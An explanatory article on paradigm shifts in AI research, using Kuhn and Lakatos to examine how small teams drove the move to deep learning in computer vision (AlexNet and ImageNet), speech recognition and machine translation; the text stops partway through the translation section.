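# Small-team breakthroughs and the replacement of established methods in AI research

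## What does it mean to overturn a research paradigm?

A research paradigm is the set of methods, exemplary results and standards of success that most researchers in a field share at a given time. Artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to build machines that do what otherwise takes human intelligence, has gone through several since the 1950s, and small groups have sometimes done the decisive work. In the best-known case, three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest in 2012 with a kind of program that most of their colleagues had dismissed. Within about two years, nearly all the contest's entrants were using it.

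People now base large claims on this history. Some hold that small teams are the natural source of new methods. Others expect a small team to suddenly achieve superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every domain, or think we can predict when the next breakthrough will come from the intervals between past ones. These claims are hard to assess unless their terms are defined precisely. "Small" may refer to the number of authors or the amount of funding, and a breakthrough may be dated from the first paper or the first product.

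An established method is the approach that most of a field uses and judges new methods against. A challenger is a method proposed to replace it. The established method has been overturned, or replaced, once most researchers in the field have stopped using it for their main tasks. Quite often, researchers instead build the challenger's useful parts into the established method and keep using it, which is called absorption.

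### Neural networks, compute and benchmarks

The program that won in 2012 was a neural network, which consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a simple function of the sum to the next layer. In a network for recognizing handwritten digits, the input is the brightness of every pixel and the output is ten probabilities, one per digit. The weights, also called parameters, start random, so the first outputs are useless.

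Training is the process of improving the weights with examples. The standard procedure, which Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains at more length, is backpropagation. It begins at the last layer and works backwards, computing for every weight $w$ how much a slight increase would change the error $L$. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

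$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After enough examples, anywhere from thousands to trillions, the network gives a high probability to "2" when it receives a picture of a two. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers.

Compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train or test a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A chip's speed is measured separately, in operations per second, and one chip running for a year can do the same total as 365 such chips running for a day. Most training is done on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games that turned out to suit backpropagation because they do many small calculations at once.

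A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a network design from 2017. Developers usually train the model further after this. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the news publication Transformer, describes the current practice, in which the model attempts coding or mathematics problems, a program checks the answers, and training rewards the correct ones. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error.

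To compare methods, researchers use benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, break a benchmark into a learning problem, a dataset with separate parts for training and evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. A model $f$ gets its score from its average error on the $n$ evaluation examples,

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

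where $\ell$ measures how far the answer $f(x_i)$ lies from the correct answer $y_i$. The evaluation examples have to stay out of training, or memory would pass for skill. DARPA, the American military research agency, made this format the norm in the late 1980s, after years of paying for grand promises that came to little. Beating the best existing score has since become the main way to justify a new method. It also gives a benchmark a limited life. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that served for years as a proving ground, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, and researchers regard the problem as solved.

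*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) dates the dominance of symbolic AI from the late 1960s to the late 1980s. Engineers interviewed experts and recorded their knowledge as if-then rules, for instance linking excess bilirubin to a patient's pallor. Extracting such rules could take years, and the resulting systems were brittle. In the statistical era that followed, programs derived their own rules from labelled examples, but people still had to translate the raw material into features, so that a medical scan entered the program as "inflammation" or "large spots on the liver". Deep learning removed most of that labour, because the layers of a network learn useful features directly from pixels or sounds. These eras reflect what most people worked on, and a method could be invented well before its era. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built a simple neural network, the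 perceptron, in the late 1950s, before symbolic AI became dominant.

### Kuhn's revolutions and Lakatos's programmes

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist and historian of science, gave "paradigm" its present use in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He called most research normal science, in which scientists take a shared framework for granted and solve puzzles within it, guided by admired past solutions (exemplars). Results that do not fit are anomalies, and scientists mostly live with them. For sixty years after Newton's original computation, his theory yielded only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee. Few people considered giving up the theory, and the error turned out to be in the mathematics used to apply it. But when especially troublesome anomalies accumulate, scientists may lose confidence in the framework, and the field enters a crisis. Some crises end when scientists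 solve the problem within the old framework, and others when they leave it for a later generation. A revolution, or paradigm shift, happens only if a new framework wins acceptance, since Kuhn insisted that scientists never give up a paradigm because of its failures alone, but only when they adopt another.

Kuhn's account fits engineering worst in its description of crisis. An observation can contradict a theory of planetary motion, but a method for recognising images makes no claim that an observation could contradict. It can only work better or worse than another method, so a field can drop a method that is still improving every year. Dhar keeps Kuhn's scheme but replaces his anomalies with bottlenecks, such as the labour of writing rules or choosing features. These seem the nearest counterpart, though a bottleneck adds work without refuting anything. AI researchers use the term "paradigm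 shift" freely. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), interviewers asked specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, about paradigm shifts without defining the term, and the answers often departed from Kuhn's meaning.

Kuhn recognized that a revolution can make a field lose something it used to have, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* discusses under the name "Kuhn-loss". This happened in AI when neural networks replaced expert systems. Anyone could read the rules in an expert system and see why it had reached a diagnosis. A neural network spreads what it has learned across all its weights, and nobody can read it off in the same way.

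The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered an alternative in which research programmes compete over long periods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes each programme as having a hard core of theses that its supporters will not give up and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they revise when a prediction fails. If a planet strays from its calculated orbit, for example, a Newtonian looks for an unseen body pulling on it rather than changing the law of gravitation. A programme is progressive while its successive versions predict surprising new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating when its supporters stop producing such predictions or the predictions keep failing. This verdict is provisional, because a degenerating programme can recover. The history of neural networks fits this account, since they were out of favour in the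 1970s, revived in the late 1980s, and out of favour again by 2008.

Lakatos's scheme is hard to apply to neural networks because they have no hard core in his sense. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, point out that families of methods such as deep learning, which they call model-types, are neither theories nor sets of hypotheses. People committed to a model-type still behave much like Lakatos's scientists. When a network performs badly, they adjust its settings or blame a shortage of data or compute. But without predictions of new facts, it is unclear how to tell a healthy programme from a degenerating one. This difficulty disappears when scientists use neural networks as models of the brain, because experiments can test what those models imply. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) applies Lakatos's scheme to them directly. In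 engineering, the closest equivalent to a novel prediction is probably success on a task that the designers did not have in mind.

Neither account settles how people choose between rivals. Kuhn held that competing paradigms are incommensurable, meaning they lack a common measure. Dotan and Milli argue that benchmarks don't provide a neutral one, even though they score every method on the same examples. If one method does better with little data and another with a lot, the winner depends on how much data the test supplies, and researchers tend to think it should supply the amount that suits the method they already favour. On their reading, when the field changed methods after 2012, it also began to judge progress in settings where data and compute were plentiful. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) relays a similar argument from Koch and Peterson, who partly blame narrow benchmarks for the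 rapid fading of several rival methods after about 2014. A benchmark victory is therefore not neutral, and a challenger needs a field that accepts the test as well as a high score on it. It doesn't follow that the switch was arbitrary, since the rivals may have faded mainly because they were worse at things people wanted done.

### How large a change?

One way to grade changes in AI is by how much of their existing practice researchers have to discard.

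The smallest kind of change replaces a single component. Each unit in a network applies a simple function to its weighted sum, and for a long time this function was usually an S-shaped curve. Researchers replaced it with the ReLU, $\max(0, x)$, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. They could keep the rest of the network as it was. Dotan and Milli note that many people consider this change essential to the revival of deep learning, so the size of a change is a poor guide to the size of its effects.

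A new architecture rearranges the whole network. Before 2017, the standard networks for language were recurrent, meaning they processed a sentence in order, with each step depending on the one before. The transformer instead connects every position in the text directly to every other, so the number of sequential steps in each layer is constant rather than proportional to the number of tokens. Backpropagation and the training data could stay the same, but skill in designing recurrent networks lost much of its value.

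A new way of learning changes the source of a network's knowledge. The first transformers learned translation from pairs of sentences, about 4.5 million of them for English and German. LLMs use much the same architecture but learn from ordinary text, without translators or labellers supplying the answers, and can do many tasks. Some researchers want to change the source again, by building systems that learn from their own experience and need no human text.

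The rarest kind of paradigm change is a new idea of what AI is. When researchers went from writing knowledge down to having machines extract it from data, they also changed their notion of expertise and their standard of success. They began to judge whether a system had knowledge by how accurately it predicted.

New components fall well short of a paradigm shift, and the last kind of change is clearly one. People disagree about the changes in between. Dhar treats large pretrained models as a new paradigm, separate from deep learning, because one system now serves many purposes. Transformer's article emphasizes continuity and describes today's models as enormous stacks of Rosenblatt's perceptrons. Any forecast of the next paradigm based on the spacing of past ones depends on which changes count, because the intervals between new architectures are far shorter than those between new ideas about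 what AI is.

Overturned paradigms are also hard to count because researchers sometimes incorporate an older method into the one that seemed to replace it. Before the transformer, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind did its most celebrated work with reinforcement learning, and for a while LLMs seemed to have replaced that approach. LLM developers then made reinforcement learning a crucial stage of training their models.

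### Three meanings of "small"

A small team is the group of roughly ten or fewer people who did the decisive work. Researchers usually approximate its size by counting a paper's authors, as they do when they compare teams by the disruption index, which measures whether later work that cites a paper also cites that paper's references. An author count does not show how large an organisation supported the authors or how much money they spent.

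A small team can work inside a very large organisation, as the transformer's did at Google, one of the largest in the industry. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) lists eight authors, and its note on contributions describes them working as a team. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models, and Noam Shazeer contributed several of the central mechanisms. All eight did the work at Google, including Aidan Gomez, whose listed affiliation was the University of Toronto.

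The budget is harder to classify. The larger version of the model trained for three and a half days on a single machine with eight GPUs, using about $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. In the paper's comparison, the best earlier system for English-to-German translation had used more than three times as much compute, and the best for English-to-French about fifty times as much. But the small figure covers only the final run. The same note credits Niki Parmar with tuning and evaluating "countless model variants", and two other authors with long days spent building the software. The full budget for the discovery also includes those experiments and eight salaries.

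The Toronto group of 2012 was small in all three senses, with three authors, a university laboratory and two GPUs, although it relied on a dataset that another laboratory had spent more than two years assembling. By contrast, Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver, the former head of reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, founded to pursue learning from experience, is a new company without a product, but it raised more than a billion dollars in April 2026. Independence and low cost matter at least as much as the number of authors to the idea that a few outsiders might overtake the large laboratories, and the transformer did not come from an independent team.

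### Four dates for one breakthrough

The question of how long a breakthrough took has no single answer either, because a new method passes several milestones:

- Discovery is the first publication of the method.
- A convincing demonstration is a result that persuades researchers outside the group.
- Adoption comes when most researchers in the field use the method.
- Deployment is routine use in a product or a leading model. The time from discovery to this point is the discovery-to-deployment gap.

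A discovery can be hard to date. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation popular, but others had found the basic idea earlier. A successful demonstration also does not always convince people. Dotan and Milli recount that Jürgen Schmidhuber's team, at a Swiss research institute, won four computer vision contests with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012, and the field barely changed. Strictly, a benchmark score supports conclusions only about similar data. Before people change what they work on, they must also judge that the success will carry over to other problems. A different contest prompted that judgement in the autumn of 2012.

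The milestones can also come from different organisations. Google researchers published the transformer, but OpenAI worked out how to scale it up and turned it into a mass product, ChatGPT.

A method can also be widely deployed before most researchers adopt it. By the mid-1990s, banks were processing cheques with neural networks that Yann LeCun had developed at Bell Labs, well over a decade before most computer vision researchers took up the method. Understanding AI reports that his system at one point read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States. Neural networks took about ten years from the 1986 paper to reach a product and 26 to gain acceptance in the field. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of the deep learning revolution, instead dates the start of the shift to 2013, which makes the change look almost immediate.

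## How did three researchers change computer vision in 2012?

In 2010, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li launched the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, the contest that changed researchers' minds in 2012. Programs had to name an object in each photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. They could make five guesses per photograph, because a picture often shows several things and the organisers had labelled only one. The score, called the top-5 error, was the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong. Random guessing gives an error of 99.5%. The second-best team in 2012 managed 26.2%. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with 15.3%, using a neural network later known as AlexNet.

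### Collecting the images

Li began work on the ImageNet dataset at Princeton in 2007. She had already built a collection of 9,000 images in 101 categories, and had noticed that programs did better with larger and more varied training sets. She wanted ImageNet to include every kind of object people commonly encounter. From WordNet, a database of English words, she took about 22,000 countable nouns. Her group typed each noun and its synonyms into several search engines, then repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian to get more results.

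Somebody then had to check that each picture matched its intended category. According to Understanding AI, Li planned to hire undergraduates until she and her student Jia Deng calculated that the job would take them more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cut this to about two years. Several workers voted on each image. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that the number of votes varied with the category. It might take five people to agree that a cat was Burmese, and far fewer to agree that it was a cat. In an independent check, 99.7% of the labels were right.

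The full collection grew to 14 million images. For the contest, the organisers chose 1,000 categories with about 1.2 million training images, and from 2011 they kept the labels of the 100,000 test images secret. The leading contest until then, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and roughly 20,000 images.

### The established pipeline

Nearly all the strong entries of 2010 and 2011 processed a photograph in the same sequence of stages, most of which people had designed by hand.

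The program first covered the photograph with small overlapping patches and summarised each one in a descriptor. The most popular descriptor, SIFT, divides a patch into a 4 × 4 grid. For each cell, it records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions, which gives 128 numbers per patch.

A photograph yields thousands of descriptors, but a classifier needs a single list of fixed length, so the next stage, encoding, combined the descriptors into one. In the simplest version, researchers grouped the descriptors from the training images into a few thousand typical patches, called visual words, and the program counted how often each word occurred in a photograph. Fisher vectors, a later refinement, recorded how a photograph's descriptors deviated on average from the typical ones. Both methods discarded the descriptors' positions, so many systems also pooled the results separately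 over quarters and smaller blocks of the image and joined the lists.

The last stage was usually a support vector machine (SVM). For each category it learns weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$w \cdot x + b$$

is positive when the list $x$ comes from a picture of that category and negative otherwise, with as wide a margin between the two groups as possible. The program then ranks the categories by their scores.

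The SVM learned from the labels, but the descriptors stayed as their designers had made them. If a descriptor ignored colour, training the SVM could not recover it. Researchers therefore improved their systems by adding more kinds of descriptor and averaging more classifiers, with diminishing returns. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and the best entry of this kind in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the organisers changed some categories each year (in 2012 they added 90 breeds of dog), but the 2012 result shows little sign of progress.

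Few people in the field saw this as a reason to try neural networks. Around this time the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, who had built the cheque-reading networks at Bell Labs, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

### A network that learned from pixels

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the team's entry, a network that took pixel colour values as input, with only the average subtracted. The researchers trained every layer at once using backpropagation, so errors in the output could change the features in the first layers, which was impossible in the older systems.

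AlexNet has eight layers of weights, and the first five are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image. In the first layer each filter covers a square of 11 × 11 pixels in three colours and moves four pixels at a time. At position $(i, j)$ it computes

$$y_{i,j} = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{u,v,c} w_{u,v,c}\; x_{4i+u,\,4j+v,\,c}\Big)$$

where $x$ is the brightness of a pixel in colour $c$, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. Because the filter has the same 363 weights at every position, it can recognise an edge anywhere in the picture after learning it once. The 96 filters of this layer need about 35,000 weights between them. If every input were connected separately to every output, the layer would need some 44 billion. Later convolutional layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, and after some of them a max-pooling step keeps only the largest value in each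 small neighbourhood. Three fully connected layers then turn the result into 1,000 probabilities.

After training, many of the first-layer filters responded to edges at particular angles, and others to blobs of colour. These learned filters were rather like the hand-designed descriptors.

The network trained faster because its units were ReLUs instead of the older S-shaped functions. An S-shaped function flattens for large inputs, so its derivative is close to zero and backpropagation barely changes the weights. A ReLU does not flatten for positive inputs. In a test on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times faster than the same network with S-shaped units.

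With 60 million parameters and 1.2 million images, the network could easily have memorised its training set. Krizhevsky and colleagues took two main precautions against this:

- Data augmentation makes new training images out of old ones. They cut random squares of 224 × 224 pixels from images of 256 × 256 and mirrored them, which multiplied the number of possible inputs by 2,048, though these were of course very similar to one another. They also shifted the colours slightly, as a change of lighting would.
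- Dropout sets the output of each unit in the first two fully connected layers to zero with probability one half, at random, every time the network sees an image. A unit then cannot rely on any particular other unit being present. At test time all the units are active and their outputs are halved to compensate. Training took about twice as many steps with dropout, but without it the network overfitted badly.

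The network was too big for the three gigabytes of memory on a single GTX 580, a consumer graphics card. Krizhevsky split the filters evenly between two cards, which exchanged results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through the images. Krizhevsky kept the computer in his bedroom at his parents' house and spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network before the contest (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*).

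### Which networks produced the winning figure?

The team got the 15.3% error rate by averaging the predictions of seven networks. It had first trained two of them on all of ImageNet, about 15 million images, not just the contest images.

| Entry | Training images | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| One network | Contest images | 18.2% |
| Average of five networks | Contest images | 16.4% |
| One network with an extra convolutional layer | All of ImageNet, then contest images | 16.6% |
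| Average of the five and two trained first on all of ImageNet | Both | 15.3% |
| Runner-up: several classifiers using Fisher vectors | Contest images | 26.2% |

The fairest comparison is probably between the error rates of 16.4% and 26.2%, since both teams averaged several models and used only the images provided. A single network would still have won by eight points. Chance can't explain a gap this large, because with 100,000 test images the margin of error on each rate is under half a point. The next two teams were close behind the runner-up, at 27.0% and 27.1%.

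### How the field was persuaded

Krizhevsky presented the result at a workshop in Florence in October 2012. LeCun stood up and called it a turning point in the history of computer vision, but Hsu writes that veteran researchers remained unconvinced.

Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) recall in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* that skeptics' main doubt was whether success at classification would carry over to detection. A detector has to draw a box around every object of the kinds it is looking for. A classifier can sometimes succeed without finding the object, for instance by labeling any picture of a meadow "cow". The Toronto team had already partly answered this doubt by also winning the 2012 task of naming an object and drawing a box around one example of it, with 34.2% error against 50.0% for the next team. But many vision researchers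 trusted the PASCAL VOC benchmark, where pictures contain several objects, and it had far too few images to train a network of AlexNet's size.

Girshick and his three colleagues at Berkeley found a way around this shortage. They first trained a copy of AlexNet to classify ImageNet photographs, then continued the training on the small PASCAL set. Their detector, R-CNN, works as follows:

1. An existing algorithm proposes about 2,000 regions of the picture that might contain an object.
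2. The program stretches or squeezes each region to a fixed size and runs it through the network, which turns it into 4,096 numbers.
3. An SVM for each category scores those numbers.
4. The program discards any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring box of the same category.

PASCAL VOC counted a box as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least half of the area the two covered together. The score, mean average precision, is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. On the 2010 edition, R-CNN scored 53.7%. Deformable part models, the popular hand-designed method, scored 33.4%, and the best system on the leaderboard scored 40.4%.

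The most telling comparison was with a University of Amsterdam system that used the same region proposals but described each region with SIFT and visual words. That system scored 35.1%. R-CNN scored 50.2% even without its final step of adjusting the boxes, so most of R-CNN's advantage must have come from the learned features. The result answered the objection directly, and Jitendra Malik, one of the paper's four authors, had himself doubted that neural networks could compete with hand-designed features.

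R-CNN also shows that the old pipeline did not disappear all at once. It replaced only the features and kept the region proposals and SVMs. In the 2013 ImageNet detection contest, a year after AlexNet, the winner still relied on hand-designed colour descriptors and used a convolutional network only to adjust the scores. It scored 22.6%, well below the 31.4% that Girshick and colleagues later reached on the same test. Other teams that entered convolutional networks did much worse, with scores as low as 11.5% and 1.0%, so knowing that such networks could work was evidently not enough.

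Classification changed faster. In 2013 the contest attracted 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and Russakovsky and colleagues report that the "vast majority" of entries used deep convolutional networks. In 2014 almost all of the 36 teams did. Some were newcomers, but established groups switched too. Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman of Oxford were on the team that came third in 2012 with SIFT and Fisher vectors, and two years later they came second with a convolutional network of up to 19 layers. The Toronto group had made its GPU code public, so others did not have to write their own.

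The winning entry's error rate fell to 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts a trained person's error rate at about 5%. The organisers retired the classification contest in 2017, when the best entry's error rate was 2.25%.

### What the three researchers inherited

Little of AlexNet's design was new. The Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima designed a network with alternating convolutional and downsampling layers in 1979, and in 1989 LeCun's group trained convolutional networks with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. A network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters. AlexNet had one more layer and a thousand times as many parameters.

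Researchers had also trained such networks on graphics cards in 2006, though those networks were fairly shallow. In January 2011, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues presented a much more flexible program in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*. Two of the four cards in their machine were GTX 580s, the model Krizhevsky later used. The group, based at the Swiss institute IDSIA, set records on three benchmarks. A year later, in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) averaged the predictions of several networks, much as the Toronto team later did. They cut the lowest error rate on CIFAR-10 from 18.5% to 11.2%, and their networks made half as many mistakes as people did on German traffic signs. They presented this work at the main computer vision conference in the summer of 2012, a few months before the meeting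 in Florence.

Hsu argues that the field responded to AlexNet and not to these results because the Swiss group's datasets were smaller. Most were, but one contained 939,000 training images of handwritten Chinese characters in 3,755 categories, nearly as many images as the ImageNet contest provided and almost four times as many categories. The content of the images probably mattered more. Each showed a single character, scaled to 40 × 40 pixels and centred. Many computer vision researchers had long known that neural networks could read handwriting, and they wanted to recognise objects in ordinary photographs, with clutter, odd angles and bad lighting.

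Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led the Swiss group, thinks AlexNet gets too much of the credit. In his essay *2011*, Schmidhuber (2021) traces ReLUs back to Fukushima in 1969 and dropout to a similar technique from 1990. He adds that neither is necessary for winning vision contests, and that the important step was making convolutional networks fast on GPUs. He is an interested party, but a good part of this is supported by the fact that his group won its contests with S-shaped units and without dropout. It is less clear that the same recipe would have worked on ImageNet in 2012. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units, and they needed dropout to control overfitting. They also cite both Swiss papers and compare their two-card design to the network in the 2011 paper.

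The paper allows an estimate of how much some of the Toronto group's own refinements contributed. Using two cards, which allowed a larger network, lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 points. Damping a unit's output when neighbouring filters respond strongly at the same spot lowered it by another 1.2, and letting the pooling regions overlap lowered it by 0.3. Adding these gains together probably overstates their combined effect, yet the total is only about a third of the eight-point gap between a single AlexNet and the runner-up. Most of the advantage presumably came from training a large convolutional network on a great many labelled photographs, which depended on other people's work. In the 2017 reprint of their paper, the three researchers give much of the credit to those who developed convolutional networks over many years, and call Li's dataset the essential missing ingredient.

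The three researchers contributed the decision to combine these pieces and the skill to make them work together. Sutskever believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and in 2011 he talked Krizhevsky into trying ImageNet. Krizhevsky had already written fast GPU code for CIFAR-10 and extended it to run on several GPUs. Hinton, who had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, supervised the project. Hinton's own summary was that Sutskever thought they should do it, Krizhevsky made it work, and he himself got the Nobel Prize. Without them the change would probably have come a little later. The Swiss group had fast code and suitable GPUs by early 2011, and might well have demonstrated the same thing if it had entered the same contest.

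## How did speech recognition, translation and language processing change methods?

Speech researchers were already giving up their established method when AlexNet won its contest in autumn 2012. Translation researchers did the same over the next four years, and the rest of language processing followed after the transformer appeared in 2017. As in computer vision, a few people did the early work in each case, but large companies joined much sooner than they had in vision.

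### Speech: a network inside the old system

For about two decades, most speech recognisers combined hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures. They cut a recording into overlapping 25-millisecond frames, starting 10 milliseconds apart, and turned each frame into a few dozen numbers describing its frequencies. A hidden Markov model represents each speech sound, or phone, as a short chain of states, typically three for its beginning, middle and end. At every frame the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, so the same chain fits fast and slow speakers.

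The Gaussian mixture measured how well a frame $x$ fitted a state $s$, using a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves:

$$p(x \mid s) = \sum_{m} c_m \, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_m, \Sigma_m)$$

Each curve has its own centre $\mu_m$, spread $\Sigma_m$ and weight $c_m$. People pronounce a phone differently depending on the sounds around it, so large systems had thousands of states for phones in different contexts, with dozens of curves for each state. A program called the decoder then searched for the sentence that best combined acoustic fit with a plausible sequence of words.

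Neural networks had competed with Gaussian mixtures since the late 1980s. A network estimates $p(s \mid x)$, the probability of each state given the sound. Dividing that by how common the state is gives a number the decoder can use in place of $p(x \mid s)$. Dahl, Yu and colleagues recall in *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2012) that these hybrids looked promising in the mid-1990s. But their gains were small, and Gaussian mixtures were much easier to train on clusters of computers. Around 1999 researchers began using networks to compute extra input features for the Gaussian mixtures, and for about a decade the established method absorbed the newer one in this way.

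In 2009, three Toronto researchers, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, returned to the hybrid in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*. They used several hidden layers (the layers between input and output), where earlier hybrids had mostly used one. Networks this deep were hard to train from random weights, so the researchers first trained each layer in turn to model the patterns in the layer below, without labels. After this stage, called pre-training, they trained the whole network with backpropagation. On TIMIT, a small benchmark of read sentences, their best network got 23.0% of phones wrong, against 24.4% for the best earlier method.

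That is a modest gain on an easy test, and improvements on TIMIT often failed to carry over to larger tasks. The result mattered mostly because two Microsoft researchers, Li Deng and Dong Yu, saw it. They and Hinton had organised the workshop where the Toronto group presented the work. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) write in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* that the network was only slightly better than the best existing single system, the hidden trajectory model, which Deng and Yu had helped develop. But when the Microsoft researchers compared the two systems' errors, they found them very different, and this persuaded them to look further.

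George Dahl, one of the Toronto students, then interned at Microsoft, where he and three researchers tried the method on spoken business searches made on mobile phones amid music, traffic and other voices. Their main technical change was to have the network predict the existing system's 761 context-dependent states, instead of a smaller set of states that represented individual speech sounds regardless of context. The share of sentences with an error fell from 36.2% to 30.4%. They submitted the paper in September 2010, less than a year after the workshop.

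The result that persuaded most speech researchers came from Switchboard, a public benchmark of recorded telephone conversations. Its score is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, cut it from 27.4% to 18.5%. Earlier advances had usually brought much smaller gains. The intermediate results show where this one came from:

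| Acoustic model | Training speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 309 hours | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one frame at a time | 309 hours | 29.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, 11 frames at a time | 309 hours | 25.7% |
| Network with seven hidden layers, 11 frames at a time | 309 hours | 19.6% |
| The same, after further refinement | 309 hours | 18.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures adapted to each speaker, several passes | 2,000 hours | 18.6% |

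A network with one hidden layer did worse than Gaussian mixtures when given a single frame of input, and beat them by less than two points when given 11. The deep network with 11 frames had the same number of parameters as the one-layer network, about 45 million, so the six-point difference between them comes from depth, not size. The Toronto recipe had rested on "a lot of intuitive guesses". Pre-training, the part that first made deep networks trainable, contributed less than one point. Deng and colleagues later concluded that it was unnecessary with enough labelled speech, as long as the random starting weights had a suitable scale.

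In November 2012, Hinton, Deng and nine other researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published a joint review, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*. It compared deep networks with Gaussian mixtures on five large tasks, and the networks made fewer errors on all five. The reduction in errors ranged from about a third on Switchboard to 7% on broadcast news. On the news task, IBM researchers also returned to the earlier approach of adding a deep network to the old method, using it only to supply features to Gaussian mixtures. That system had the same 17.5% error rate as the full hybrid, which replaced the mixtures. Replacing them was therefore not always more accurate than keeping them, but it did leave a simpler system.

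In August 2012, Vanhoucke (2012) announced in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* that Google had put a neural recogniser into Android. By late 2013 the reduction in errors on Switchboard had passed 40%, and Seide (2013), in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, called it arguably the field's largest gain from a single technology. Neural networks seem to have taken three or four years to go from first result to dominance. But they had replaced only the Gaussian mixtures. The hidden Markov models stayed, the decoder hardly changed, and researchers used the old system to label each frame of the training data with its state.

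### Translation: from phrase tables to one network

The established method in translation was the phrase-based system, which learned from millions of sentences paired with human translations. It built a table of short phrases and their likely equivalents. To translate a new sentence, it split the sentence into phrases, looked them up and tried different orders. It scored each candidate by combining the phrase probabilities with a language model's estimate of how natural the output was. The language model needed no paired sentences, so it could learn from huge amounts of ordinary text in the target language. Developers tuned the system's many parts separately.

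Researchers compared systems by BLEU, short for Bilingual Evaluation Understudy, which measures overlap with a human translation:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times \min\!\big(1,\, e^{1 - r/c}\big) \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the machine's output that also occur in the human version. The length of the output is $c$, the length of the human translation is $r$, and the term containing them penalises output that is too short. BLEU gives no credit for a good translation in different words, and its value depends on details such as how the scoring program separates punctuation. The best English-to-French system of 2014 scored 35.8 or 37.0 depending on the program used, so small differences between papers' scores can mean very little.

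Most comparisons used data from WMT, an annual translation competition. Two papers from September 2014 used that year's English-to-French test. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) came from three researchers at Google, including Sutskever, who had worked on AlexNet two years earlier. They used two recurrent networks. The encoder read the English sentence one word at a time and compressed it into 8,000 numbers. The decoder started from these numbers and produced the French words one by one, each depending on those before. The researchers found that feeding in the English words in reverse order raised the BLEU score from 25.9 to 30.6. They had no complete explanation, but suspected that training became easier because the first English words now came right before the first French ones.

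Even so, a single network scored below the phrase-based baseline of 33.3. Averaging five networks raised the score to 34.8, the first time a purely neural system had clearly beaten a phrase-based one on a large task. The best system in the 2014 competition still scored higher, at 37.0. Training took about ten days on eight GPUs.

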